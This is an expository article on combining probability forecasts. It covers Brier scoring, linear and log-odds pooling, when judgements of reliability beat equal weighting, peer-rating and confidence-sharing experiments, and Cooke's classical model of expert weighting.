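# Weighting Forecasters by Perceived Reliability or by Track Record

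## How forecasts are scored, weighted and combined

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a government defaults on its debt within a year. Weather services, intelligence agencies and engineers who assess nuclear plants often have several such forecasts for the same event, from different people or computer models. The forecasts rarely agree, and combining them into one requires deciding how much each forecaster counts. Each forecaster's share is called a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The simplest choice is equal weighting, which gives every forecaster the same weight. Every alternative depends on some view of who is more reliable, which may come from reputation, the forecasters' own confidence or the accuracy of their earlier forecasts. Researchers have compared these schemes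 since the 1960s and found equal weighting surprisingly hard to improve on.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster says 75% and the event happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. Some researchers add the squared differences for both "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every score. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) uses the same forecast as its worked example and scores it 0.125 on this doubled scale. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to find skilled forecasters, also uses the doubled scale. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25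 in some publications and 0.5 in others. The worked figures that follow use the smaller scale.

Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q but reports r. The expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster reports, and the first is zero only when r equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting their honest belief. Statisticians call such a score proper.

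Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, defines calibration as a match between forecasts and frequencies, so events that a forecaster puts at 75% should happen about 75% of the time. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who correctly sorts the days into a half with a 10% chance of rain and a half with a 50% chance is just as well calibrated, but has a better score of 0.17. The Brier score captures both calibration and the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones, which is why most comparisons of weighting schemes use it or a similar score.

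### Pooling several forecasts

Suppose forecaster A puts the chance of a debt default at 2%, B at 10% and C at 40%, and all three get equal weight. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities, here 17.3%. The log-odds pool averages the logarithms of the odds (1 to 49, 1 to 9 and 2 to 3) and converts the result back into a probability, here 10.3%. The linear pool is higher because A and B are close together in percentage points and C is far above them, so C pulls the average up. In log-odds, A is almost as far below B as C is above, so the pool ends up close to B. Giving C half the weight and A and B a quarter each raises the linear pool to 23% and the log-odds pool to 15.1%.

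Neither the linear pool nor the log-odds pool is right in general. In *Some Selected Consensus Approaches*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper, Abramson proved that the linear pool is the only rule that meets a short list of natural conditions. Two of these conditions are that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the weights and on the probabilities people gave to that event, and that forecasters who all agree get their shared number back. But the linear pool can make unrelated events look related. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two unrelated events a 20% chance and another gives each 80%. Their forecasts for both events happening are 4% and 64%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 50% for each event and 34% for the pair, although two unrelated events at 50% should both happen only 25% of the time. In the log-odds pool, one forecast of exactly 0 makes the pooled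 probability 0, however small that forecaster's weight. Norman Dalkey proved in 1972 that no pooling rule keeps all the laws of probability at once. Abramson advises matching the pool to the score, since the plain average suits squared-error scores and the geometric mean, on which the log-odds pool rests, suits logarithmic scores.

Under the Brier score, the average of several differing forecasts always scores better than those forecasts do on average. If the government does not default, A, B and C score 0.0004, 0.01 and 0.16, an average of 0.057, while the equally weighted linear pool scores 0.030. If it does default, the average is 0.710 and the pool scores 0.683. The gain is 0.027 either way, which is the variance of the three forecasts. Beating the average member therefore shows only that the members disagreed. A weighting scheme has to beat the equally weighted pool, which is much harder.

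### Where the weights come from

Winkler's 1968 paper *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* is an early list of ways for a decision maker who knows little about some quantity to combine several experts' probability distributions into one. Winkler compared mathematical formulas with methods in which the experts get feedback or talk to each other. According to Abramson's summary, the formulas weighted experts either equally or in proportion to some ranking of expertise, such as the experts' ratings of themselves. Later schemes have drawn their weights from five sources.

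- None. Equal weighting requires no test questions and no waiting. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, recommend it to ecologists with little money for these reasons, but add that many people distrust it, partly because it counts participants whom others regard as poorly informed.
- Self-reported confidence. Forecasters rate their own expertise, for instance from 1 to 5, or give a range for an unknown quantity, and the organiser puts more weight on narrow ranges.
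- Peer ratings. Forecasters score each other for expected accuracy. In a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each member of a group decides how much weight every member deserves, including themselves, and moves to the resulting average; then they all do it again. If at least one member gets some weight from everybody, the forecasts converge. Suppose that A and C each split their weight evenly between themselves and B, while B keeps half and gives the others a quarter each. B ends up with a weight of one half, A and C with a quarter each, and the group settles on a 15.5% chance of default.
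- Track record. The organiser computes performance weights from earlier questions whose answers are known. Hemming and colleagues set this apart from ratings by oneself or by peers because it checks the forecaster against an outside truth. Roger Cooke's classical model, which tests experts on questions from their own field, is the best-known formal version.
- Relation to other people's answers. The organiser looks at how each forecast, or each forecaster's guess about the rest of the group, compares with what the group actually says. No outcome is necessary.

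Peer ratings are easy to confuse with methods that use other people's answers. If A says that C knows a lot about government debt and deserves eight out of ten, A has rated a person. If A guesses that B and C will average 25%, A has made a meta-prediction about their answers, which can be exactly right even if A thinks neither of them is reliable. A proxy score, one of the intersubjective measures that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, doesn't require forecasters to judge each other at all. The organiser compares A's own forecast of 2% with the group's 17.3% and records the squared gap, 0.024. B gets 0.005 by the same method and C gets 0.051. This relies on the crowd usually being closer to the truth than most of its members. Where it is, scoring against the crowd's forecast can be better than scoring against the event. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* combines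 a simulation with a study of 894 people who gave both forecasts and meta-predictions. In the simulation, under some conditions, the crowd's forecast was a more reliable guide to the best possible forecast than a single outcome, which is partly luck.

Seaver reviewed early experiments that based weights on past performance, self-ratings or ratings by others, and found little or no difference between them. Seaver's explanation is that weighted averages are "flat", meaning that large changes in the weights make small changes in the result. If two forecasts are ten percentage points apart, moving the weight on one of them from a half to two thirds moves the pool by less than two points. Flatness limits both the gain from good weights and the damage from bad ones, but not to the same degree, and that difference determines when a judgement about reliability is worth using.

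### When a judgement of reliability pays

Take two forecasters whose errors average out to zero. Their errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, which measures how far they tend to err together. Give the first forecaster weight w and the second 1 − w. The expected squared error of the combined forecast is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)σ₁₂.

Plotted against w this is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

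w* = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂),

a formula that *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) uses in re-examining an earlier analysis by Smith and Wallis. At any other weight the error exceeds this minimum by K(w − w*)², where K is the denominator of the formula. So the cost of a wrong weight grows with the square of its distance from the best one.

Equal weighting is a distance d from w*, so its loss relative to the best weighting is Kd². A judge may know how unequal the weights should be but have to guess which forecaster deserves the larger one. A correct guess gives w* and no loss. A wrong guess swaps the two weights, which puts w on the other side of one half, at distance 2d from w*, and gives a loss of 4Kd². If the judge is right with probability p, the expected loss is 4(1 − p)Kd², which is lower than the loss from equal weighting only when p is greater than 75%.

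If two forecasters make independent errors with variances 1 and 2, the best weight on the better forecaster is two thirds, which gives an average squared error of 0.67. Equal weights give 0.75, and reversing the best weights gives 1.0. When a judge decides which forecaster is better, a correct call therefore lowers the error by 0.083 compared with equal weights, and a wrong one raises it by 0.25. The judge must be right three times out of four to match equal weights. A judge who is right 60% of the time has an average error of 0.80 and would do better to use equal weights.

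K and d both drop out of the condition, so the threshold is 75% whether the forecasters are nearly equal or far apart, and whether or not their errors are correlated. The amount gained or lost does depend on the forecasters. With variances of 1 and 4, for example, the expected squared error is 0.8 at the best weights, 1.25 with equal weights and 2.6 with reversed weights. The result carries over to Brier scores under the linear pool, because the expected Brier score is the squared distance from the true chance plus a term that no weighting alters. The threshold assumes that the judge is equally likely to be right about every pair. A judge whose mistakes fall mostly on nearly equal pairs, where they add little error, can beat equal weights with a somewhat lower hit rate.

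Misjudging the size of the gap is less serious than misjudging its direction. A weight beats equal weighting if it is closer to the best weight than 50% is, so in the example with variances 1 and 2 the better forecaster can get anything between 50% and 83%. Giving the better forecaster all the weight is too much, and produces an error of 1.0, the same as having the weights backwards. With independent errors, choosing one forecaster beats averaging the two only if the judge chooses the better one and the other's error variance is more than three times as large.

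### Moving only part of the way

The 75% threshold applies to a judge who acts on a guess as if it were certain. A more cautious judge can start from equal weights and move only a fraction f of the way towards the weights that the guess implies. A correct guess then leaves the weight (1 − f)d from the best value and a wrong one leaves it (1 + f)d away, so the expected cost is

Kd² [1 − 2f(2p − 1) + f²].

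This is lowest at f = 2p − 1, where it equals Kd² [1 − (2p − 1)²], which is less than the extra error from equal weighting for any p above 50%. A judge who is right 60% of the time should move a fifth of the way, and one who is right 90% of the time should move four fifths of the way. The table gives the resulting squared errors for the forecasters with variances 1 and 2, where equal weighting always gives 0.750.

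| Chance the judge is right | Error with full weights | Error with partial weights | Partial weight on the favoured forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.833 | 0.750 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.800 | 0.747 | 53% |
| 75% | 0.750 | 0.729 | 58% |
| 90% | 0.700 | 0.697 | 63% |
| 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 67% |

At 60% the improvement over equal weighting is less than half of one percent. Partial weights mostly prevent a weak judgement from doing harm, but the judgement still adds little. The judge does not need to know p exactly, since any fraction below 2(2p − 1) does better than equal weighting, so it is safer to move too little than too much.

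Some forecasters have arrived at milder weights by feel. The course notes *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* give the textbook rule for independent errors, which weights each estimate by the inverse square of its error width, but recommend something closer to the plain inverse in practice because real errors are seldom independent. The notes describe this reason as shaky, since dependence can also call for more extreme weights. The partial-weight argument is a better defence. For variances of 1 and 2, the plain inverse puts 59% on the better forecaster, about halfway between equal and optimal weights, which is the right weight for a judge who picks the better forecaster about three times in four.

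A computed track record is open to the same kind of error as a human judge, because the organiser has to estimate the weight from a limited number of past questions. The estimated weight beats equal weighting only if its typical error is smaller than d. Suppose that the forecasters' errors follow a normal distribution and the organiser already knows that they are independent. By a rough calculation, estimated weights then become worthwhile after about seven past questions when the variances are 1 and 2, and after about 120 when they are 1 and 1.2. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise tournament organisers with enough resources to ask at least 100 questions before choosing their best forecasters.

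Economists call the persistent success of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle, and their leading explanation is error in estimating the weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this work, points out that this explanation holds only if the possible gain from the best weights is small, since the error would not otherwise outweigh it. The review cites work by Elliott that bounds this gain and shows that it is often too small to make up for the error.

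With three or more forecasters, the best weights depend on more than accuracy. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that equal weights are best if all the forecasters are equally accurate on average and every pair disagrees to the same expected degree. Two forecasters always meet the second condition because they form only one pair, but three may not. Suppose that A, B and C each have an error variance of 1, but A and B read the same newsletter and always make the same error, while C errs independently. Equal weights give an expected squared error of 0.56. Giving C half the weight and A and B a quarter each reduces it to 0.50, yet a judge who correctly rated all three as equally accurate would have had no reason to favour C. David Budescu and Eva Chen's contribution score, one of the measures in Atanasov and Himmelstein's review, is designed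 for such cases. It measures whether the pooled forecast gets better or worse when one forecaster is removed.

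## People who rate one another in expert workshops and laboratory pairs

Peer ratings are the easiest alternative to equal weighting, because an organiser can collect them in a few minutes, without past questions and before anyone knows an outcome. They help only if the raters can tell who will be closer to the truth. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this with 123 life scientists, including specialists in medicine, epidemiology, animal health and ecology, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010.

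### Rating colleagues after a one-minute introduction

Each workshop had between 13 and 25 participants, from relative novices to people with over 40 years of experience. Participants first spent about a minute each telling the others about their training, experience and current role. They then privately scored themselves and everyone else from 0 (no expertise) to 10 (highly expert), according to how well they expected each person to do on test questions about the workshop's subject. A participant's peer rating is the average of the scores the others gave them.

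The test had five to ten factual questions, which the organisers drew from unpublished experimental results, regulatory databases and similar sources. For each question, participants gave the lowest and highest values they thought realistic, a best guess, and how confident they were that the range contained the true value. They then saw everyone's answers, discussed the differences with a facilitator, and privately answered again. In two of the workshops, half the participants saw the other answers but did not discuss them.

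Burgman and colleagues scored each person's best guess. For each question they rescaled the guesses and the true value so that the lowest number became 0 and the highest became 1. They then added 1 to both the guess and the truth and took the logarithm of their ratio, ignoring its sign. Suppose the guesses run from 10 to 60 and the truth is 20. A guess of 40 becomes 0.6, the truth becomes 0.2, and the error is log(1.6/1.2), or 0.125. A perfect guess scores 0 and the worst possible one about 0.30, so a negative correlation between peer rating and error means that higher-rated people were closer to the truth.

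| Workshop | People | Questions | Peer rating with self-rating | Peer rating with years of experience | Peer rating with error, before discussion | Peer rating with error, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine, Melbourne | 21 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.55 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
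| Public health | 25 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.62 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

Participants largely agreed on who the experts were. Across all six workshops, peer ratings and self-ratings correlated at 0.85, and agreement was strong even where most people had never met. More years of experience were associated with higher ratings in every workshop. Publications and qualifications were significantly associated with ratings in only two workshops each, partly because in some groups everyone had a relevant postgraduate degree. People rated themselves slightly lower than their peers did, and senior people were less modest than junior ones.

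The link with accuracy was much weaker. None of the twelve correlations with error is statistically significant, and three of them have the wrong sign by more than a hair. Among the frog ecologists, higher-rated people did slightly worse before discussion and better after it, because several of the most experienced participants improved a lot once the group had clarified the questions. (The paper's text describes the early figure of 0.19 as a link with better performance, but on an error scale it is the reverse.)

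### How much the ratings were worth

Burgman and colleagues concluded that peer status cannot identify the accurate people in a group, and that the only way to find them is to test everyone. The data support testing everyone more strongly than they support the idea that status carries no information.

These workshops were too small to detect a modest correlation reliably. If the true correlation were −0.3, a workshop of 20 people would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. Nine of the twelve correlations are negative, and the plain averages are −0.17 before discussion and −0.21 after it. A rough pooled estimate, which gives larger workshops more weight and treats all six as measuring the same correlation, is −0.19 before and −0.18 after, with a 95% interval from about −0.37 to 0.01 in both cases. The two rounds are not independent evidence, because the same people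 answered the same questions twice. Still, higher-rated people were most likely a little more accurate.

The scoring also understates any link. Over five to ten questions, much of a person's score is luck, which weakens the correlation. If luck accounted for half the variation in scores, a correlation of −0.19 with measured error would correspond to one of −0.27 with underlying error. The rescaling adds more noise. In the example above, one wild guess of 1,000 would cut the error of the person who said 40 from 0.125 to 0.009, so the question would barely affect the comparison among the sensible guessers.

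Even on a generous reading, the ratings are too weak to justify fully adopting the weights they imply. If ratings and errors follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of size r, the higher-rated of two people is more accurate with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. A correlation of 0.19 gives 56%, and 0.27 gives 59%. The judge in the previous section needed 75% to match equal weights, which requires a correlation of about 0.71. A judge who is right 56% of the time should move only about an eighth of the way from equal weights towards the weights the rating implies, and the gain would be too small to notice.

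Asking for both self-ratings and peer ratings doesn't help much either. When two ratings each correlate with accuracy at r and with each other at ρ, their average correlates with accuracy at r√(2/(1 + ρ)). With r at 0.19 and ρ at 0.85, averaging the two raises the correlation from 0.19 to 0.20. If they were uncorrelated, it would rise to 0.27. The overlap is not surprising, because peers in workshops of strangers had little to go on except what each person had just told them. A colleague who has watched someone's predictions fail might know something the person would not admit, but peers can't learn that from a one-minute introduction.

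Averaging over many raters may not solve this. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who score experts' competence. The scores are averaged into weights, and the experts decide by weighted vote. When each expert is right with a known probability p, the best weight is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). With these weights, one expert who is right 90% of the time outvotes five who are right 60% of the time. The averaged scores can reach the best weights even if no single judge knows how competent anyone is, provided that the judges are independent and some further conditions hold. In the paper's tests, votes weighted by the judges' perceptions were less accurate than votes with the log-odds weights, though in many cases close. Burgman's raters did not fit the ideal conditions well, because they all heard the same introductions and apparently all gave higher ratings for years of experience.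 If experience is misleading, it biases all their ratings in the same direction, and averaging does not remove the error.

Burgman and colleagues also compared the best-regarded person in each workshop with the group average. The average did about as well or better, except among the risk analysts, whose top-rated member was the second most accurate person in the room and slightly beat the average. This comparison slightly favors the group, because it uses the individuals' answers from before the discussion and the group's answers from after it, and discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops. Comparing the top-rated person's final answer with the final average would be more informative.

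The workshops also compared experts only with other experts. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally beat laypeople on facts in their own field, and that experience improves the judgement of weather forecasters, who get quick and unambiguous feedback. So reputation may be good enough for deciding whom to invite, but of little use for weighting the people who come. In the University of Melbourne's *Harnessing the power of experts*, Burgman later made a stronger claim, based on a five-year experiment with the US intelligence service. He said that experience, publications and status are "no guide" to a person's ability to judge an unknown fact, and that only past performance on similar questions is. The results of his own workshops are more accurately described as showing that experience, publications and status are a poor guide.

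### Pairs who tell each other how sure they are

The workshop participants rated one another before seeing any answers. People who work together for hundreds of rounds, and learn each time who was right, should judge each other more accurately. Psychologists have studied this with pairs who look at faint images, a task in which researchers can measure each partner's ability precisely.

In the experiments in *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), two people watched two very brief displays, each with six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others, and each person privately chose which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity s, which is how sharply their choices switch from one display to the other as the difference in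 contrast grows, and the pair's sensitivity in the same way.

Bahrami and colleagues compared four accounts of what partners might pass on to each other:

- They share only their choices and in effect toss a coin when they disagree. The pair's sensitivity is then the average, (s₁ + s₂)/2.
- They learn from feedback who is better and follow that person, which gives the larger of s₁ and s₂.
- They share how confident they are on each trial, which gives (s₁ + s₂)/√2.
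- They share the full signal, meaning both what they saw and how reliable their eyes are. This gives √(s₁² + s₂²).

In the model of sharing confidence, let c be the true difference in contrast between the displays, positive if the odd patch was in the second one. Each person's impression x is c plus random noise of size σ, and their sensitivity s is proportional to 1/σ. The model defines confidence as x/σ, the strength of the impression in units of the person's own noise. The partners add their confidences and choose the second display if the total is positive and the first if it is negative. On average the total is c(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂). Each confidence has noise of size 1, so the total has noise of size √2, and the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. The pair does better than its better partner alone only if the worse partner's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better partner's.

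Below that point the worse partner harms the pair's decisions, even though both partners report their confidence honestly. Each partner's confidence is their impression divided by its noise. Ideal pooling would divide by the noise a second time, so that a person with poor eyesight counts for less even when they feel sure. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains that the listener can't do this, because they receive the impression and its reliability as a single ratio and can't separate the two. The table shows what the four formulas predict when the better partner has a sensitivity of 1.

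| Worse partner's sensitivity | Coin toss | Follow the better partner | Share confidence | Share the full signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.04 |

Fifteen pairs of people with similar eyesight performed significantly better together than their better member did alone, so they were not just tossing a coin or deferring to one partner. Bahrami and colleagues then tested eleven new pairs, secretly adding visual noise for one partner, both or neither on random trials to make the partners unequal on some of them. Pairs still gained from working together when the noise was equal. When it was unequal, they did not reliably beat their better member, and they usually did worse if the weaker partner's sensitivity was less than 0.4 times the stronger partner's. Across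 all conditions, the gain rose with the ratio of the partners' sensitivities almost as the confidence formula predicts, with a slope of 0.60 (predicted 0.71) and an intercept of 0.74 (predicted 0.71).

Two further experiments separated the effects of talking and feedback. Fourteen pairs learned the right answer after every trial but could exchange only their choices, and they did no better than their better member. Eleven pairs talked freely but never learned who was right, and they still outperformed their better member. Knowing how sure a partner felt about a particular image helped in a way that knowing the partner's general ability did not. The best case for letting self-reported confidence affect the weights is that an average track record can't show which of a person's answers are likely to be wrong.

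The noise in these trials moved unpredictably between the partners. According to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, the loss remained in later experiments where the same partner always got the noise, which gave pairs a stable difference to adapt to. The loss disappeared when pairs reported confidence through a non-verbal system that the experimenters supplied, but equally able pairs then gained less than they did from open conversation.

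### Partners who count each other as equals

Even partners who can't tell a good impression from good eyesight could use their history of right and wrong answers to give the weaker partner's opinion less weight. *Equality bias impairs collective decision making across cultures* (Mahmoodi and colleagues, 2015) measured how far people do this. Pairs in Denmark, Iran and China did a similar visual task for 256 trials. When the two disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to make the final decision, and afterwards both learned who had been right. From these decisions, Mahmoodi and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave their partner's opinion relative to their own, and compared it with the weight that would have produced the most correct answers.

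People in all three countries gave their partner's opinion nearly the same weight as their own, whatever the real difference in ability. The weaker partner gave their own opinion too much weight and the stronger partner gave theirs too little. Mahmoodi and colleagues called this equality bias. It persisted when participants saw a running tally of each partner's score and when one partner had a harder task. Cash rewards for accurate joint decisions did not remove it either, according to Big Think's *To Protect Team Cohesion, We Treat All Opinions Equally*. University College London described the bias as apparently universal in Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), though three countries are a small sample for that claim.

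These partners had good evidence about who was better, so they had less reason to lean towards equal weights than people with little idea. If one partner is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, and their errors are independent, the better one will have more correct answers after 128 trials about 97% of the time. That is far above the 75% at which a judge can safely act on full weights. The loss from sharing confidence as equals is small when partners are similar and grows quickly as they diverge. In the table above, it is less than 1% of the achievable sensitivity when the worse partner is 0.8 times as sensitive as the better one, and 12% when the ratio is 0.3.

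Burgman's scientists agreed on a ranking after one-minute introductions, yet these partners barely adjusted after hundreds of scored trials. This may be because overruling a partner has consequences, while giving a private score from 0 to 10 does not. The review *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that treating everyone as equal may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for difficult decisions. It adds that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to see.

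Larger groups seem to do something similar. In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, simulated groups that weighted votes optimally by confidence beat simple majority voting. Real groups also took confidence into account, but gave their more confident members less influence than the optimal rule would. An organiser who collects the answers and calculates the weighted result can avoid this problem, since no one has to overrule a colleague in person.

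*Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* reports that partners who had gained nothing from working together do better when they skip the private answers and negotiate from the start. It also replicated the improvement with visual noise added for one partner. This finding is a little awkward for procedures like Burgman's, which collect private answers before any discussion. An organiser needs those answers to score people and build a track record, but collecting them may encourage participants to treat each other as equals.

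### Judging someone else's answer

To give a partner the right weight, a person must estimate how likely the partner is to be right. The partner's own confidence is another estimate of this, and several experiments have compared the two.

Koehler and Harvey (1997), in *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, had people identify 60 countries from an outline of the border and facts such as area and literacy rate, and state the probability that each answer was right. Observers then saw the answers, but not the stated probabilities, and judged how likely each answer was to be right. In another experiment, people guessed the dates of 100 historical events, and both they and observers judged the chance that the true year fell within a set range around each guess. Koehler and Harvey also used a simulated clinic, in which players chose drug doses to bring a patient's mood score into a target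 range and saw the result each month. Harvey, Koehler and Ayton (1997), in *Judgments of Decision Effectiveness*, used a version of the clinic in which a "doctor" made the decisions while a "nurse" sat alongside and watched.

The table compares the average confidence and Brier scores of the people who answered with those of the observers. The last column, calculated from the published components of the Brier scores, shows the score someone would get by using each player's overall success rate as the forecast for every answer.

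| Task | Success rate | Own confidence | Observer's confidence | Own Brier score | Observer's Brier score | Repeating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying countries | 32% | 38% | 50% | 0.115 | 0.208 | 0.188 |
| Dating events | 23% | 43% | 47% | 0.227 | 0.270 | 0.166 |
| Clinic, separate observer | 27% | 60% | 53% | 0.292 | 0.278 | 0.165 |
| Clinic, observer alongside | 37% | 62% | 52% | 0.288 | 0.235 | 0.211 |

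People judged their own answers better than observers did on the two knowledge tasks. Koehler and Harvey attribute this to the rejected options. Someone who chose France after considering Spain and Poland still has those options in mind, while an observer sees only "France" and finds it plausible. Asking observers to think of an alternative before judging made no difference. For the historical dates, their alternatives missed by 126 years on average, compared with 155 for the original guesses, but they were no better at judging how reliable the original guesses were. Having seen a guess, they produced one near it and may then have taken the agreement as support.

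In the clinic, the observers' forecasts were more accurate, although the difference was negligible with separate observers and only marginally significant with observers alongside the doctors. The advantage came from lower confidence. Harvey and colleagues split the Brier score into two parts and found that the nurses were better calibrated than the doctors but no better at telling which treatments would work. A doctor picks the treatment they believe in most, and anyone else is likely to believe in it somewhat less, which helps when everybody is overconfident. The nurses lost their advantage when they had to propose treatments of their own, and they were then more overconfident about their own proposals than the doctors were.

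Later experiments have mostly used quick perceptual decisions. In *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, thirteen observers watched other people make decisions and judged whether each one was likely to be right. They did better than chance but much worse than the people who made the decisions. *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication* found no such gap when people observed their own decisions in the same way as someone else's, so having made a decision is not enough to give someone an advantage in judging it.

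Observers also misjudge the confidence that people express. Participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* discounted advisers who were overconfident in general, but by much less than they should have. They also paid too little attention to changes in an adviser's confidence from one trial to the next, which were highly informative. An organiser can correct for this by rescaling each forecaster's confidence, if there are enough past answers to show how confident that forecaster usually is and how often they are right.

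Past answers would have helped in Koehler and Harvey's experiments as well. Only the people identifying countries had a better Brier score than someone who repeated each player's success rate as the forecast for every question, and no group of observers did. That success rate is known only in hindsight, so an organiser would have to estimate it from earlier questions, with the errors that come from small samples. But the organiser would need only a set of questions with known answers, not insight into anyone's thinking.

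## Cooke's classical model and weights from test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the late 1980s and named it for its resemblance to classical hypothesis testing. Analysts have used it to estimate the effects of nuclear accidents, the burden of food-borne disease and the hazards of the long eruption on Montserrat for clients who could not wait for the outcomes. The experts answer the client's questions and, usually, ten or so seed questions from the same field. For one seed question, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Seed questions have to come from the experts' own work, because Cooke, Max Mendel and Wim Thijs found in 1988 that results on almanac questions did not predict results on questions from the field.

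### Turning answers into weights

For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the bottom interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the top one.

The expert's first score, statistical accuracy, measures how well the true answers fit this pattern. If there are N seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers in interval i and pᵢ is the expected share, the analyst calculates

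2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match. The score is the p-value of this number, which the analyst looks up in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. It is roughly the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

Experts could do well on this score by giving very wide ranges, so a second score measures informativeness. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and widens it by 10% at each end. A flat distribution over this range, or one that is flat on a logarithmic scale for quantities that span orders of magnitude, represents knowing nothing. If fᵢ is the fraction of the range that the expert's interval i covers, informativeness is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / fᵢ), averaged over the questions.

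The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff, and makes the remaining weights proportional to the products. The client receives the linear pool of the experts' distributions with these weights. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that the cutoff is needed to make the product a proper score in the long run, but the theory does not determine its value. Analysts usually try the possible cutoffs and keep the one whose pool scores best on the seed questions. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Statistical accuracy affects the weights far more than informativeness does, because it varies by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while informativeness typically varies by less than a factor of three.

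Suppose A and B are the only panel members who meet the cutoff. On each of ten seed questions, the background range runs from 0 to 100, A answers 30, 50 and 70, and B answers 40, 50 and 60. Both have the right middle value on average, but B is more certain.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 | 1.15 |
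| Product | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

B's ranges are half as wide as A's, which doubles B's informativeness, but they miss four true answers where A's miss two, which divides B's statistical accuracy by eight. If A answers 20, 40 and 60 on one of the client's questions and B answers 60, 70 and 80, the pool's median is 60 with equal weights and 45 with these performance weights. With a cutoff above 0.10, A would get all the weight and the median would be 40.

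An expert gets no credit for an accurate best guess alone. Hemming and colleagues point out that an expert whose middle value was exactly right on nine questions out of ten could still fail the usual 0.05 threshold, because the rules put all nine answers in the same interval.

Cooke also rejects the Brier score as a basis for weights. In Cooke's example, two forecasters each predict rain for 1,000 days, with 100 days at 5%, 100 at 15% and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as the forecasts imply. For the second, it never rains on the days below 50% and always rains on the days above. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.083 against 0.168, although Cooke considers these forecasts massively inaccurate. This objection is strange, because the second forecaster is on the right side of 50% every day, and anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella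 should prefer them. Cooke's preference makes more sense for a client who has to take an expert's stated range at face value, as in an accident analysis for a nuclear plant. Because of this preference, a good result for the classical model is not necessarily a good result for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events.

### How much ten questions reveal

Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated experts of different quality to see how well the test separates them. One type was severely overconfident, like B: their 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time. On ten seed questions, an expert of this type still scores above 0.05 nearly half the time. Compared with a perfectly calibrated expert, they come out ahead 14% of the time, or 24% with five questions. So ten questions put these two experts in the right order clearly more often than the 75%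 that a judge needs to act on full weights. (That threshold was for squared errors, so the comparison is loose.)

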